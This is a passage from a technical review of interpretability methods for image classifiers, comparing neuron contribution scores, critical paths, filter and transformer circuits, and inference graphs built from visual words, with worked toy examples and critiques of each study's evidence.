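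Of the sub-networks found by testing only on sample images, 46.5% passed on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on traffic signs, 19.2% on handwritten digits and 9.5% on the TaxiNet dataset. As with the replacement values, certifying every step of the search raised the pass rate to 100% but was slow, taking about 50 minutes per search on CIFAR-10. The certified sub-networks there averaged 19.2 filters, only slightly more than the 16.5 in those found by testing on sample images.

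## Selecting the path by what each part contributes

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the original output. This requires a score for every neuron, and the path consists of the neurons with the highest scores. There are several reasonable ways to measure contribution, and they can give conflicting scores for the same neuron in the same run.

### Three scores for one neuron

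Let $\Phi(x)$ be the output for image $x$, such as a logit, and $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$. The most direct score is exact masking, which sets the neuron to zero, runs the rest of the network again and measures the change:

$$c_j = |\Phi(x) - \Phi(x;\, a_j \leftarrow 0)|$$

This takes one run per neuron. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 maps of 224 by 224 positions, so that layer alone would need about 3.2 million runs.

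The second score, which Khakzar and colleagues call NeuronMCT, is the product of activation and gradient that their perverse pruning algorithm also used:

$$c_j = \left|a_j \, \frac{\partial \Phi(x)}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

One pass through the network gives this score for every neuron. The third, NeuronIntGrad, applies integrated gradients inside the network. It scales all the activations $a^i$ in layer $i$ from zero up to their actual values and averages the slope along the way:

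$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a^i)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps.

The two-input network from the previous section is enough to separate the three. It has $a = 2$, $b = 3$, $h_1 = \text{relu}(a-b) = 0$ and $h_2 = \text{relu}(b-1) = 2$, and its output is $h_1 + h_2 = 2$. The scores for $b$ are:

- **Exact masking: 0.** Setting $b$ to zero turns $h_2$ off and $h_1$ on, and the output is still 2.
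- **Activation times gradient: 3.** Near $b = 3$ only $h_2$ responds to small changes, with a slope of 1, so the score is 3 × 1.
- **Integrated gradients over the layer: 2.** As $a$ and $b$ grow together from zero, $a$ stays below $b$ and $h_1$ stays dead. The unit $h_2$ becomes active when $b$ reaches 1, a third of the way up. The slope is therefore 0 for a third of the way and 1 for the rest, which averages 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2.

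The 0 correctly describes dependence, since removing $b$ leaves the output unchanged. The 3 is larger than the whole output. It comes from extending a straight line past the point where $h_2$ switches off. This predicts an output of −1 without $b$, which this network cannot produce. The 2 assigns the whole output to $b$.

Khakzar and colleagues justify integrated gradients as an approximation to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages a neuron's effect over every possible set of other neurons in the layer that might be present with it. In this example, the two differ:

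| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients over the layer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley value divides the credit equally because $a$ would produce an output of 2 if $b$ were absent, even though $b$ was present and $a$ had no effect. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead neuron always has a Shapley value of zero, but that result doesn't apply here because $a$ is live.

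The choice of score therefore depends on the claim being made. Exact masking is the right measure of whether the output depended on a particular neuron, but a poor way to trace how the output arose, because it gives zero to any neuron with a backup. In the example, it cannot distinguish $b$, which produced the output, from $a$, which did nothing. The other two scores both recover the path $\{b, h_2\}$, but neither shows that the network needed $b$. A sensible procedure is to select the path with integrated gradients and then mask the selected neurons, separately and together, before calling any of them necessary.

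Activation times gradient takes little compute and can replace the other two scores when few thresholds lie between the neuron and the output. In the last layer before the logits, all three scores have the same size because only a weighted sum remains. Consistent with this, Khakzar and colleagues found that the paths chosen by NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad overlapped more towards the end of the network and differed mainly in the early layers.

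NeuronMCT ignores the sign of a neuron's contribution, so its path can include neurons that strongly lower the logit as well as those that raise it. NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign, so a positive cut-off excludes neurons that lower the logit.

The scores also depend on which neurons are scaled. The formula for NeuronIntGrad that Khakzar and colleagues print scales only neuron $j$. If $b$ rises from 0 to 3 while $a$ stays at 2, $h_1$ contributes a slope of −1 over the first two-thirds of the way, and $h_2$ contributes a slope of +1 over the last two-thirds. The average slope is zero, so the score is the same as with exact masking. If the whole layer is scaled together, the scores add up to the output minus the output with that layer set to zero. Khakzar and colleagues need this property because they rank neurons from all layers in a single list.

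In the image-generation test from the previous section, the contribution paths produced recognisable figs for the fig photograph. For the bird photograph, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye.

### Heat maps from a frozen path

A path of neurons can also be used to map the pixels that matter to it. Khakzar and colleagues compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels while holding the neurons outside the path constant, rather than setting them to zero, and call this the pathway gradient.

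They also prove that the frozen network is locally linear, which means that within some distance of the image, its output changes in proportion to changes in the pixels. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Neurons outside the path are held constant, so they can't switch. Neurons on the path all have activations above zero, so a small enough change to the image won't switch them off.

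In the two-input network, freezing everything outside $\{b, h_2\}$ leaves an output of $\text{relu}(b-1)$, which is linear for all $b$ above 1. In the original network, $h_1$ becomes active once $b$ falls below 2, and the output stays at 1 as $b$ falls further. At $b = 1.5$, the frozen network therefore gives 0.5 and the original gives 1.

The theorem shows that the gradient is stable for the frozen network, but not how far the original network behaves the same way. It also proves that a linear region exists without giving its size. The proof requires every neuron on the path to be active, so it covers paths selected by contribution but not those found by pruning.

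To check the heat maps, Khakzar and colleagues removed pixels and measured the effect on the original network, not on the path. In the first test, they removed the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. In the second, they removed the top-ranked pixels from the dataset, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Lower numbers are better in both. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird photographs.

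| Heat map | Low-ranked pixels removed, ImageNet | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Path from NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Path from NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Path from NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

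The first row, the ordinary gradient, is a control. Dead neurons pass on no gradient, so the method would give the same result if the path contained every live neuron. Restricting the path to the top 30% of neurons, as in the ResNet-50 tests, cut the first score from 0.046 to 0.010. Selection clearly improves the maps. They also changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, unlike the maps from guided backpropagation.

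Khakzar and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than pixels because pixels are correlated. Removing one pixel of a bird would not change an ideal classifier's answer, whichever other pixels were present, so every pixel of the bird would score close to zero. A neuron stands for a group of pixels that tend to occur together.

They also conclude that the experiments validate the paths themselves. This inference is weaker, because the tests remove pixels rather than neurons. Grad-CAM, which uses no path through the earlier layers, does about as well, though its maps are coarser. Smoothing the map, which doesn't alter the path, improved the retraining result on CIFAR-10 by more than the difference between the two ways of scoring neurons. A comparison with heat maps from randomly chosen live neurons would have tested the paths more directly.

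### Paths from relevance, and from pixels

Another family of scores divides the output among the neurons layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the predicted class and distributes it over the neurons of the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed to it. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, and continues back to the pixels. The relevances in each layer add up to the logit, and a negative relevance counts against the class.

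Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, use these scores to define a critical decision path. In each layer, they take the neurons with the largest positive relevance until the total exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the logit $g(x)$:

$$\sum_{j \in s_i} R_j > \alpha \, g(x), \qquad R_j > 0 \text{ for every } j \in s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the set of neurons selected in layer $i$. Its size varies with the image, because a layer whose relevance is concentrated in a few neurons needs fewer of them to reach the total. Programmers check whether their tests exercise every route through a program, and Xie and colleagues wanted an equivalent measure for testing a network.

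They set neurons to zero and counted how often the label changed. The table gives results for the $\alpha$ they chose for each network, which was always between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Images and network | Average share of each layer on the path | Label changes with path masked | Label changes with everything else masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 layers | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
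| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG-16 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

Most of these paths are both sufficient and necessary by the label test. The last column is the stronger evidence, though some of the neurons masked there may already have been dead, so masking them would have no effect. The column for masked paths is hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues did not mask random sets of the same size as a control. Zeroing 41% of every layer could well change the label whichever neurons they chose.

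They did, however, divide each path into fifths by relevance and mask one fifth at a time, so the sets they compared were equal in size. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, masking the top fifth changed 97.9% of labels and masking the bottom fifth changed 22.6%. With ImageNet classes, the figures were 73.2% and 6.2%. In both cases, the ranking was informative. But in the 12-layer network, masking the top fifth changed only 9.1% of labels, although masking the whole path changed them all. Its evidence seems to be spread over many neurons that can substitute for each other.

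The choice of $\alpha$ also determines whether paths can distinguish classes. With $\alpha = 0.7$ on the ImageNet classes, two paths from the same class overlapped by 54.9% on average, and two from different classes by 32.2%. With $\alpha = 1$, the overlaps were 99.9% and 97.9%. The path then contained 98.8% of each layer, and it preserves the label because it is almost the whole network.

To describe a class, Xie and colleagues cluster the paths of its training images and keep the neurons that appear in most paths of a cluster. In the 12-layer network, these shared paths contained 5.4% of each layer on average, and masking everything else changed 1.6% of labels. These results look better than those for single-image paths, but the test uses only images that the network already assigns to the class, so a sub-network that labeled every image "cat" would pass the test for cats.

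In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) instead follow each pixel forward through the network. A pixel under a three-by-three filter affects nine neighbouring outputs, one for each position in which the filter covers it. The weights applied to the pixel, arranged by output position, form the filter rotated by 180 degrees. They therefore rotate the filters, add 1 to every weight, and propagate the pixel through the layers. At each stage they apply masks from the original run to block inactive positions and those that pooling discarded. Another mask keeps only the feature maps already judged important for the classification. The pathways with the largest totals are the pixel's main pathways.

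Adding 1 to each weight is meant to make a pathway grow stronger from layer to layer, but it makes the score a worse measure of contribution. Weights in a trained network are usually much smaller than 1. A weight of 0.05 becomes 1.05 and a weight of −0.05 becomes 0.95, so a connection that suppresses the next filter counts almost as much as one that excites it. The totals probably depend more on which connections were active than on the signals they carried.

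On VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, the largest pathways tended to run through the feature maps that mattered for classification. The mask for important maps would guarantee this, but Lyu and colleagues also found a close match without the mask in a few images. They represented each image by the share of its area assigned to each of 5,696 feature maps. Across 60 CIFAR-10 images, these representations differed significantly between classes. As with the learned gates earlier, this shows that the pathways vary with the image. They did not remove any pathways to see whether the label changed, so the evidence that the network depended on them is weak.

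### From single filters to groups

A list of high-scoring neurons doesn't show how they affect one another. Early researchers traced these effects manually. In a series of articles that began in 2020 in the online journal *Distill*, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. They traced circuits in which filters for lines combine into filters for curves. To find a filter's inputs, they ranked the filters in the previous layer by the size of the weights connecting them to it, according to *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025).

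*NeurFlow* automates the tracing and replaces weight size with a contribution score. Its unit is a group of filters, because one filter often responds to several unrelated patterns and several filters can respond to the same one. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Cut images of the class into patches of different sizes and find the 50 patches that most activate a target. The first target is the logit of the class.
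2. Score each filter in the layer before with integrated gradients, using the target's activation on those patches as the output.
3. Keep the 16 filters with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, make each of them a target in turn, and repeat towards the input.
4. Sort each filter's patches into clusters of similar ones, group filters that share a cluster, and add up the scores between groups to obtain the strength of each connection.

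The score is meant to identify the filters that determine what the target responds to. Cao and colleagues test this by removing a set of filters and checking how many of the 50 patches that activated the target most strongly are still in its top 50. The loss is the fraction that remain, so it is 0.2 if 10 remain, and a lower loss means a more influential set. Random sets of filters rarely had a lower loss than the selected sets, and the difference was negligible when they did.

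*NeurFlow*'s choice had a modest advantage over the older ranking by weights. Across 100 target filters, it lowered the loss by a further 0.082 on ResNet-50 and 0.013 on GoogLeNet. Out of 50 patches, that is about four on ResNet-50 and less than one on GoogLeNet. Weight size was nearly as good a guide on GoogLeNet, the architecture where the hand tracing began. But ranking by weights applies only to directly connected layers, while integrated gradients can work across a block of several layers.

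Cao and colleagues also checked whether the circuits affect the label. For 50 random classes, they kept only the selected filters in one or more layers, or masked only those filters, and compared the results with random sets of equal size. Keeping the selected filters preserved accuracy far better than keeping random ones. Masking the selected filters in layer 5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet, reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random filters there had little effect. The results were less stable with only four or eight filters per target. With 20 or 24, keeping only the selected filters caused a negligible loss of accuracy.

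Random filters are a weak baseline because many filters hardly respond to any given class, so the overlap with NeuronMCT is more informative. When both methods selected the same number of filters, the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for GoogLeNet. *NeurFlow* scores most filters by their effect on the next layer, while NeuronMCT scores them by their effect on the output, so the agreement suggests that the selection depends only partly on the choice of target. Adding 50% more filters, ranked by NeuronMCT, made little difference on ResNet-50 but raised accuracy by 25% at one layer of GoogLeNet, where the original circuit evidently lacked some useful filters.

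Groups of filters are useful for investigating errors. Other researchers had suspected that ResNet-50 relies on flower petals to recognise bees, because captions of images it labelled "bee" often mentioned petals. Cao and colleagues found groups of filters for pink petals and for green backgrounds in the circuit for the bee class. On images wrongly labelled "bee", masking these groups changed the prediction, while masking random filters had little effect. This shows that the label depended on those filters, whereas the captions showed only that petals and the label occurred together.

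### Connections in vision transformers

Two recent studies trace circuits in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between patches, and blocks called MLPs process each patch separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. There are no convolutional filters to trace between these components. The studies' method of scoring and testing circuits carries over to convolutional networks, but the circuits they found are evidence about transformers.

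Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, present a method called Vi-CD that tests single connections by activation patching. This means running the network on one image while replacing selected internal values with those from a run on another. For the class "zebra", the other image is the same photograph with the zebra cut out and the hole filled in by an image generator. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the residual stream for the original image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it adds for the altered one, component $v$ receives

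$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. Patching one connection leaves $u$'s effect on all other components intact, which masking $u$ itself would not. Vi-CD goes through the connections in turn, patches each one, and leaves it out of the circuit if the effect on the class's logit is small enough. To keep the number manageable, all attention heads in a layer share one set of incoming connections.

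*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses learned features as its unit. For each layer, its authors train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. They average each feature over the patches of the image and score the connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ by

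$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\, \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\, (u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class's logit minus the average logit and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. This is activation times gradient again, applied to a connection and with the median in place of zero. The circuit starts with the $k$ highest-scoring features in the last layer. It then adds the $k$ features in the layer before with the strongest connections to those already chosen, and so on back to the first layer.

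| Study | Unit | What removal does | Size of circuit | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (convolutional) | Groups of filters, built from single filters | Knocks the filter out | 16 filters per target | Keeps high accuracy, and far more than random filters |
| Żukowska and colleagues (transformer) | Connections between heads and MLPs | Inserts the value from the image without the object | Under 10% of connections in ViT-B | Near-perfect accuracy on the class |
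| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (transformer) | Autoencoder features | Inserts the feature's median | $k$ features per layer, scored over a range of $k$ | 82.3% to 94.1% of the logit, against 27.0% to 30.2% for random features |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because the first two studies count labels, while the third measures how much of the logit the circuit recovers. The baseline for that recovery is the logit's value when every feature is at its median.

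Żukowska and colleagues compare several scores on the same networks, which helps in choosing between exact masking and its approximations. One rival method, EAP, estimates the effect of each connection from a single gradient. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it did little better than removing connections at random. Another rival, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, did better. Vi-CD, which patches each connection, reached similar accuracy to EAP-IG with about a tenth as many connections. Part of this advantage may come from updating the circuit after each removal. Vi-CD is slower than the gradient methods because it has to patch every connection at least once.

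This comparison measures accuracy only on images of the target class, so a circuit that always output "zebra" would score 100%. The evaluation of Xie and colleagues' class paths has the same gap. There is some evidence that the circuits are not this trivial, because combining the circuits of two classes gave a network that could distinguish the classes without more training.

The altered photographs also limit what the circuits can contain. The original and altered images share a background, so a connection that carries only background information has the same value in both, and patching it changes nothing. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the circuits then describe how the network recognises the object. But if the network partly recognises zebras by the grass around them, a faithful account of its decision should include the grass, which this method would leave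 out.

Circuits for the same class also differed between samples of images. Their overlap, measured as shared connections divided by connections in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8. If two circuits are the same size, each shares 75% to 89% of its connections with the other. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in the network and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one.

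The best evidence that such circuits matter comes from an experiment on OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Writing a word on a photograph can make the network classify the image by the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this error and reduced the part of their activity that the added text produced. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. They set the strength of the intervention to achieve a reduction of about 90%, so the small loss of accuracy is more informative than the drop in attacks. Suppressing the effect of text along the border of the image did more damage, lowering accuracy on clean images from 57.1% to 49.9%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection.

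In the residual replacement study, the choice of unit and the quality of the gradient both made a large difference. On the standard transformer, a basic version of the method recovered 64.9% of the logit. Selecting features by their connections to those already chosen raised this to 74.2%, and correcting for noise in the gradients raised it to 94.1%. The full procedure recovered only 61.4% when it used raw neurons instead of autoencoder features.

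Some of the circuits are small enough for a person to interpret. With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a freight car combined graffiti, a container and wheels. Removing the graffiti feature, and similar misleading features in six other classes, left the network's accuracy almost unchanged at 84.8%. The network also became better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance. Another circuit, traced from a single feature instead of a class, combined colour contrasts into lines and then lines into a curve detector, much as InceptionV1 does.

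The study also removed the circuit from the full network, which lowered the logit by 99.6% in the standard transformer, but removing random features lowered it by 78.1%. A large effect from masking is therefore weak evidence without a random set for comparison. This also applies to the masked paths of Xie and colleagues, though their networks were convolutional.

The researchers also removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how far the activations of its features in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54% in all three transformers tested, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected features therefore influence one another, but nearly half of the later features' activity remained without the earlier ones. A circuit can thus recover most of the logit even though its connections explain only part of its later features' activity.

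## Tracing the most probable route through clusters of activity

The methods in the last two sections describe paths as lists of selected filters, neurons or connections. Another way to summarize the computation is to sort images into groups, or states, at each layer by the activity they produce there, and to report each image's route through these states. A person can then look at a few dozen groups of images per layer instead of hundreds of filters.

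In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2020) fit a statistical model to the activations of a trained network and use its probabilities to build such routes. The network does not use the model's states in its own computation, so a further argument is needed to show that a probable route explains the label.

### One state for each layer

The simplest case is a fully connected network, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer and there is no grid of positions. Konforti and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 neurons in each of its first five layers, and gave every layer 40 states.

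For one image, a layer's activity is a list of 1,000 numbers. A Gaussian mixture model treats the lists from many images as coming from 40 clusters, each with a typical value for every neuron and a spread around it. ReLU leaves many exact zeros in these lists, which a bell curve almost never produces, so the model also applies ReLU to the values it draws from the bell curve.

A hidden Markov model then links the layers. In this kind of model, each hidden state depends only on the state before it, and each state produces something observable, here the layer's activity. If $h^l$ is the state in layer $l$ and $x^l$ the activity, the probability of a whole route together with the activity is

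$$P(h^1,\dots,h^L,\,x^1,\dots,x^L) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(h^l \mid h^{l-1})\; P(x^l \mid h^l)$$

where the first layer's term is just $P(h^1)$. A table holds the transition probabilities $P(h^l \mid h^{l-1})$ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Konforti and colleagues fit the tables and the clusters together by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the state of each image and updating the model to match.

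Five layers with 40 states each allow about 100 million routes. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable one without trying them all. It moves through the layers in order and keeps only the most probable route to each state. Extending those 40 routes by one layer takes 1,600 comparisons. After the last layer, it picks the most probable of the 40 remaining routes and traces it back to the first layer.

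A made-up example with two layers shows what the algorithm's choice of route depends on. Each layer has a car state and a truck state, and the two states are equally common in the first layer.

| Route | Fit in layer 1 | Transition | Fit in layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car → car | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| car → truck | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| truck → car | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
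| truck → truck | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.192 |

The car state fits layer 1 better and the truck state fits layer 2 better, but a switch from car to truck is rare, so the most probable route is truck in both layers. Activity in the later layer has changed the state assigned to the earlier one, although nothing in the network flows backwards. If the image really did look like a car in layer 1 and a truck in layer 2, the most probable route would hide the switch. In practice, the transition probably seldom outweighs the fit, because the model multiplies 1,000 terms, one for each neuron, to get the fit in a layer, and uses only one term for the transition.

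Konforti and colleagues use the routes to locate errors. One CIFAR-10 image shows a car from behind. Most images that share its state in the third layer move on to either car or truck states, and this one moved to truck states and remained in them through the last layer. They attribute this to the rear of the car looking like the front of a truck. Their supplement has a handwritten nine that a network classifies as a four. Its route stays in clusters of nines for two layers and moves to a cluster of fours after the third, which they attribute to the gap at the top of the digit. The routes locate the layer where each image left its class, but the proposed reasons come from looking at the pictures, and nobody closed the gap in the nine to see if the route changed.

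The states also become less informative as the route goes on. Konforti and colleagues measured the share of each cluster that belongs to its most common class. From the first to the fifth layer, the average was 34%, 39%, 67%, 99% and 100%. By the fourth layer, the state is little more than a class label, so the last steps of a route mostly repeat the prediction. The journal version of the work, *SIGN* (2023), adds that memorisation in fully connected networks is concentrated in a single middle layer.

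### Visual words in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer can hold several patterns at once in different places, so Konforti and colleagues give each position its own state rather than using one for the whole layer. They list the activations of all the filters at each position, which gives 512 numbers per position in a layer with 512 filters. A Gaussian mixture groups these lists, from all positions and all images, into clusters. Each cluster is a visual word, and the layer's clusters form its dictionary. All positions share the dictionary, so the same word can occur many times in one image.

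A hidden Markov model is no longer practical, because a layer now has a state for every position and each state depends on many states in the layer below. Konforti and colleagues instead fit each layer's dictionary separately, then estimate the connections by counting. The receptive field of a position in the higher layer is the set of positions in the lower layer that feed into it. Over a set of validation images, they count $N(s,t)$, the number of times word $t$ occurs in the receptive field of word $s$. Dividing by the total for $s$ gives $P(t \mid s)$, the share of positions below $s$ that hold $t$. The output layer has one fixed state per class, so its "words" are the network's predictions.

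The counts ignore where in the receptive field a word occurs. A beak to the left of an eye and a beak above it count the same, because a separate table for each offset would have too many entries to estimate.

They applied the method to three convolutional networks:

| Network | Images | Layers with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | every layer that adds a skip connection back in |
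| VGG-16 | ImageNet | the first convolutional layer of a block, four in all |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4 of the 16 such adding layers |

The four VGG-16 dictionaries had 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words, sizes chosen to fit in the graphics card's memory. Dictionaries for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would not have fitted, so each model covers one class and its neighbours, the classes that the network wrongly assigns to some of that class's images.

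The ResNet-20 clusters looked quite different from those of the fully connected network. The most common class made up only 11% to 17% of a cluster on average, where 10% would mean no preference, and the share barely rose with depth. Konforti and colleagues conclude that a convolutional network classifies an image using several words that appear in different parts of it at the same time. A single route can't represent that, so the explanation here is a graph with several words per layer.

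### Scoring a word

A graph of every word and connection would have thousands of nodes, so the method needs a rule for choosing a few. It asks which words below make a given word above most probable. Let $s$ be the word at one position in the higher layer, and $h_q$ the word at position $q$ of its receptive field $R$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid \text{words below}) = \frac{P(\text{words below} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{words below})} \approx P(s)\prod_{q \in R} \frac{P(h_q \mid s)}{P(h_q)}$$

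The approximation assumes that the words at different positions are independent of one another, both in general and when $s$ is present. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If word $t$ occurs $Q_t$ times in the receptive field, its terms are all equal, and the sum becomes

$$\log P(s) + \sum_t Q_t \log \frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

Each word below therefore adds its own amount, and that amount is its score:

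$$\text{score}(t) = Q_t \,\log \frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

Suppose one word occurs 12 times and fills 20% of positions below $s$ but only 5% of positions overall. Its score is $12 \times \ln 4 = 16.6$. Another word occurs 40 times but fills 22% of positions below $s$ and 20% overall. It scores only $40 \times \ln 1.1 = 3.8$ because it is common whether or not $s$ is present.

To build the graph, Konforti and colleagues work back from the label:

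1. Take a set of images that the network assigns to one class, or a single image, and make the class the only selected node.
2. Score every word in the layer below, adding up its scores over all images, positions and selected nodes.
3. Keep the words with the highest totals (three per layer in the published graphs) and connect them to the nodes above.
4. Make those words the selected nodes and repeat for the next layer down.

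The graphs include an arrow only if the log-ratio is positive. The arrow is green if the log-ratio exceeds 1, which means the lower word is at least 2.7 times as common below the upper word as it is in general.

When the set is a single image, only the counts $Q_t$ come from that image, and the ratios come from the validation images. Two images that contain the same pair of words therefore get the same connection between those words, even if the network used the pair differently in each image.

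### A pineapple classified as a swing

Konforti and colleagues describe the top three words for the class "pineapple" in VGG-16 as a "grassy head", a "pineapple body" and a rough texture with a round lower edge. The grassy head traced back to vegetation words in the layer below, which in turn traced back to green textures and diagonal lines.

The paper's main example of an error is a photograph of a pineapple that VGG-16 classified as a swing. The top words for "swing" were a vertical rope shape, a sand texture and a grass or foliage texture. The rope shape traced back to vertical stripes, then an isolated vertical line, and finally green and bright vertical edges near the input. ResNet-50 classified the same photograph correctly, and its top words covered the pineapple.

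VGG-16 apparently mistook upright lines against sand and greenery for the ropes of a swing. This persuasive explanation assumes that these words led the network to predict "swing", which the score does not measure.

The toy blackbird classifier from the first section makes the gap plain. Suppose blackbirds often sit on branches, and that the words fill positions as follows:

| Word | Occurrences in the image | Share of positions in "blackbird" images | Share overall | Score | Weight for "blackbird" |
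|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| branch | 30 | 20% | 10% | 20.8 | 0 |
| red patch | 6 | 4% | 1% | 8.3 | 1 |

The branch scores highest as an explanation of the label, although it adds nothing to the blackbird logit. The formula does not include the weights between the layers. In the swing graph, sand would score highly if photographs of swings tend to contain sand, even if the network does not use it.

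The independence assumption causes a related problem. A score of 16.6 multiplies $P(s)$ by $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. If $s$ fills one position in 1,000, and those 12 positions are its whole receptive field, the formula gives a probability of about 17,000, which is above the maximum of 1. Neighbouring positions overlap and tend to hold the same word, so the 12 occurrences are not independent evidence.

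This affects the ranking as well as the size of the scores. Sand, sky and grass cover large areas, so their words repeat many times, while an eye or a beak takes up only a few positions. The score therefore tends to be higher for textures and backgrounds. The supplement includes a graph for a tractor that VGG-16 misclassified as a snowplow. The graph is full of pale blue, grey and white backgrounds, and Konforti and colleagues conclude that the network recognises snowplows mainly by background colour. They may be right, but this score would tend to pick out backgrounds even if the network did not rely on them.

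The dictionaries also depend on how they are fitted. Konforti and colleagues tried two methods. One makes the clusters fit the activations as closely as possible. The other counts the words in each image, feeds the counts to a linear classifier, and adjusts the clusters so that the classifier predicts the correct label. They used the label-trained version for all the published graphs because its classification error was lower. With about 50 words in the last layer, the error of ResNet-20's dictionary was close to the network's own 8.8%. But this training favors any activity that separates the classes, and the network may not use all of it. The training targets are also the true labels rather than the network's predictions, which is an odd choice for studying the network's mistakes.

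The names can also mislead, because Konforti and colleagues added tags such as "vertical rope shape" themselves to make the figures easier to explain. Each word is a cluster, shown by the six examples that fit it best. Without its tag, the rope word is a set of patches containing an upright line, and its link to swings looks less obvious.

Konforti and colleagues report no intervention on the network, though an experiment that supported the graphs would have made these doubts matter less. A simple test would have been to replace the activity at the positions of the rope word and check whether the "swing" logit fell, with an equal number of other positions as a control. Cao and colleagues did something similar with their bee images, where masking the petal filters changed the label.

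### Keeping the words and replacing the counts

Visual words can be linked without co-occurrence counts. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) also start from the list of all filter activations at one position and look for recurring patterns in each layer, by clustering or with sparse autoencoders. But they link patterns across layers by attribution, which estimates how much a pattern in one layer contributes to a pattern in a later layer in a given image. In the blackbird example, an attribution from the branch to the blackbird logit would be zero. Kim, Han and Kwak compared several attribution formulas by inserting and deleting patterns between layers, and found integrated gradients the most faithful.

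Kim and colleagues also object to naming an activity pattern by its nearest cluster, because the cluster is a fixed prototype and the same pattern may have different causes in different images. They instead trace each pattern back to the pixels that produced it.

An experiment inside the network can go further and measure influence directly. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with activation patching, which Żukowska and colleagues used on connections. For each image, they take a matched copy without some visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replace the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy. If $z$ is the logit of the original class, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

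$$W = \frac{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{after the swap}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{without the cue}}}$$

If the logit is 8 with the cue, 5 without it and 5.6 after the swap, $W$ is 0.8.

They found that the cue's trace in the activity first spreads beyond its original location while $W$ stays high. Later $W$ drops, and swapping the activity at the original location no longer undoes the cue's effect. Reading visual words by position can therefore be misleading, because in a late layer the activity at one spot may reflect something elsewhere in the image. The patch under a word may not show what produced it.

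### Routes from the nearest cluster

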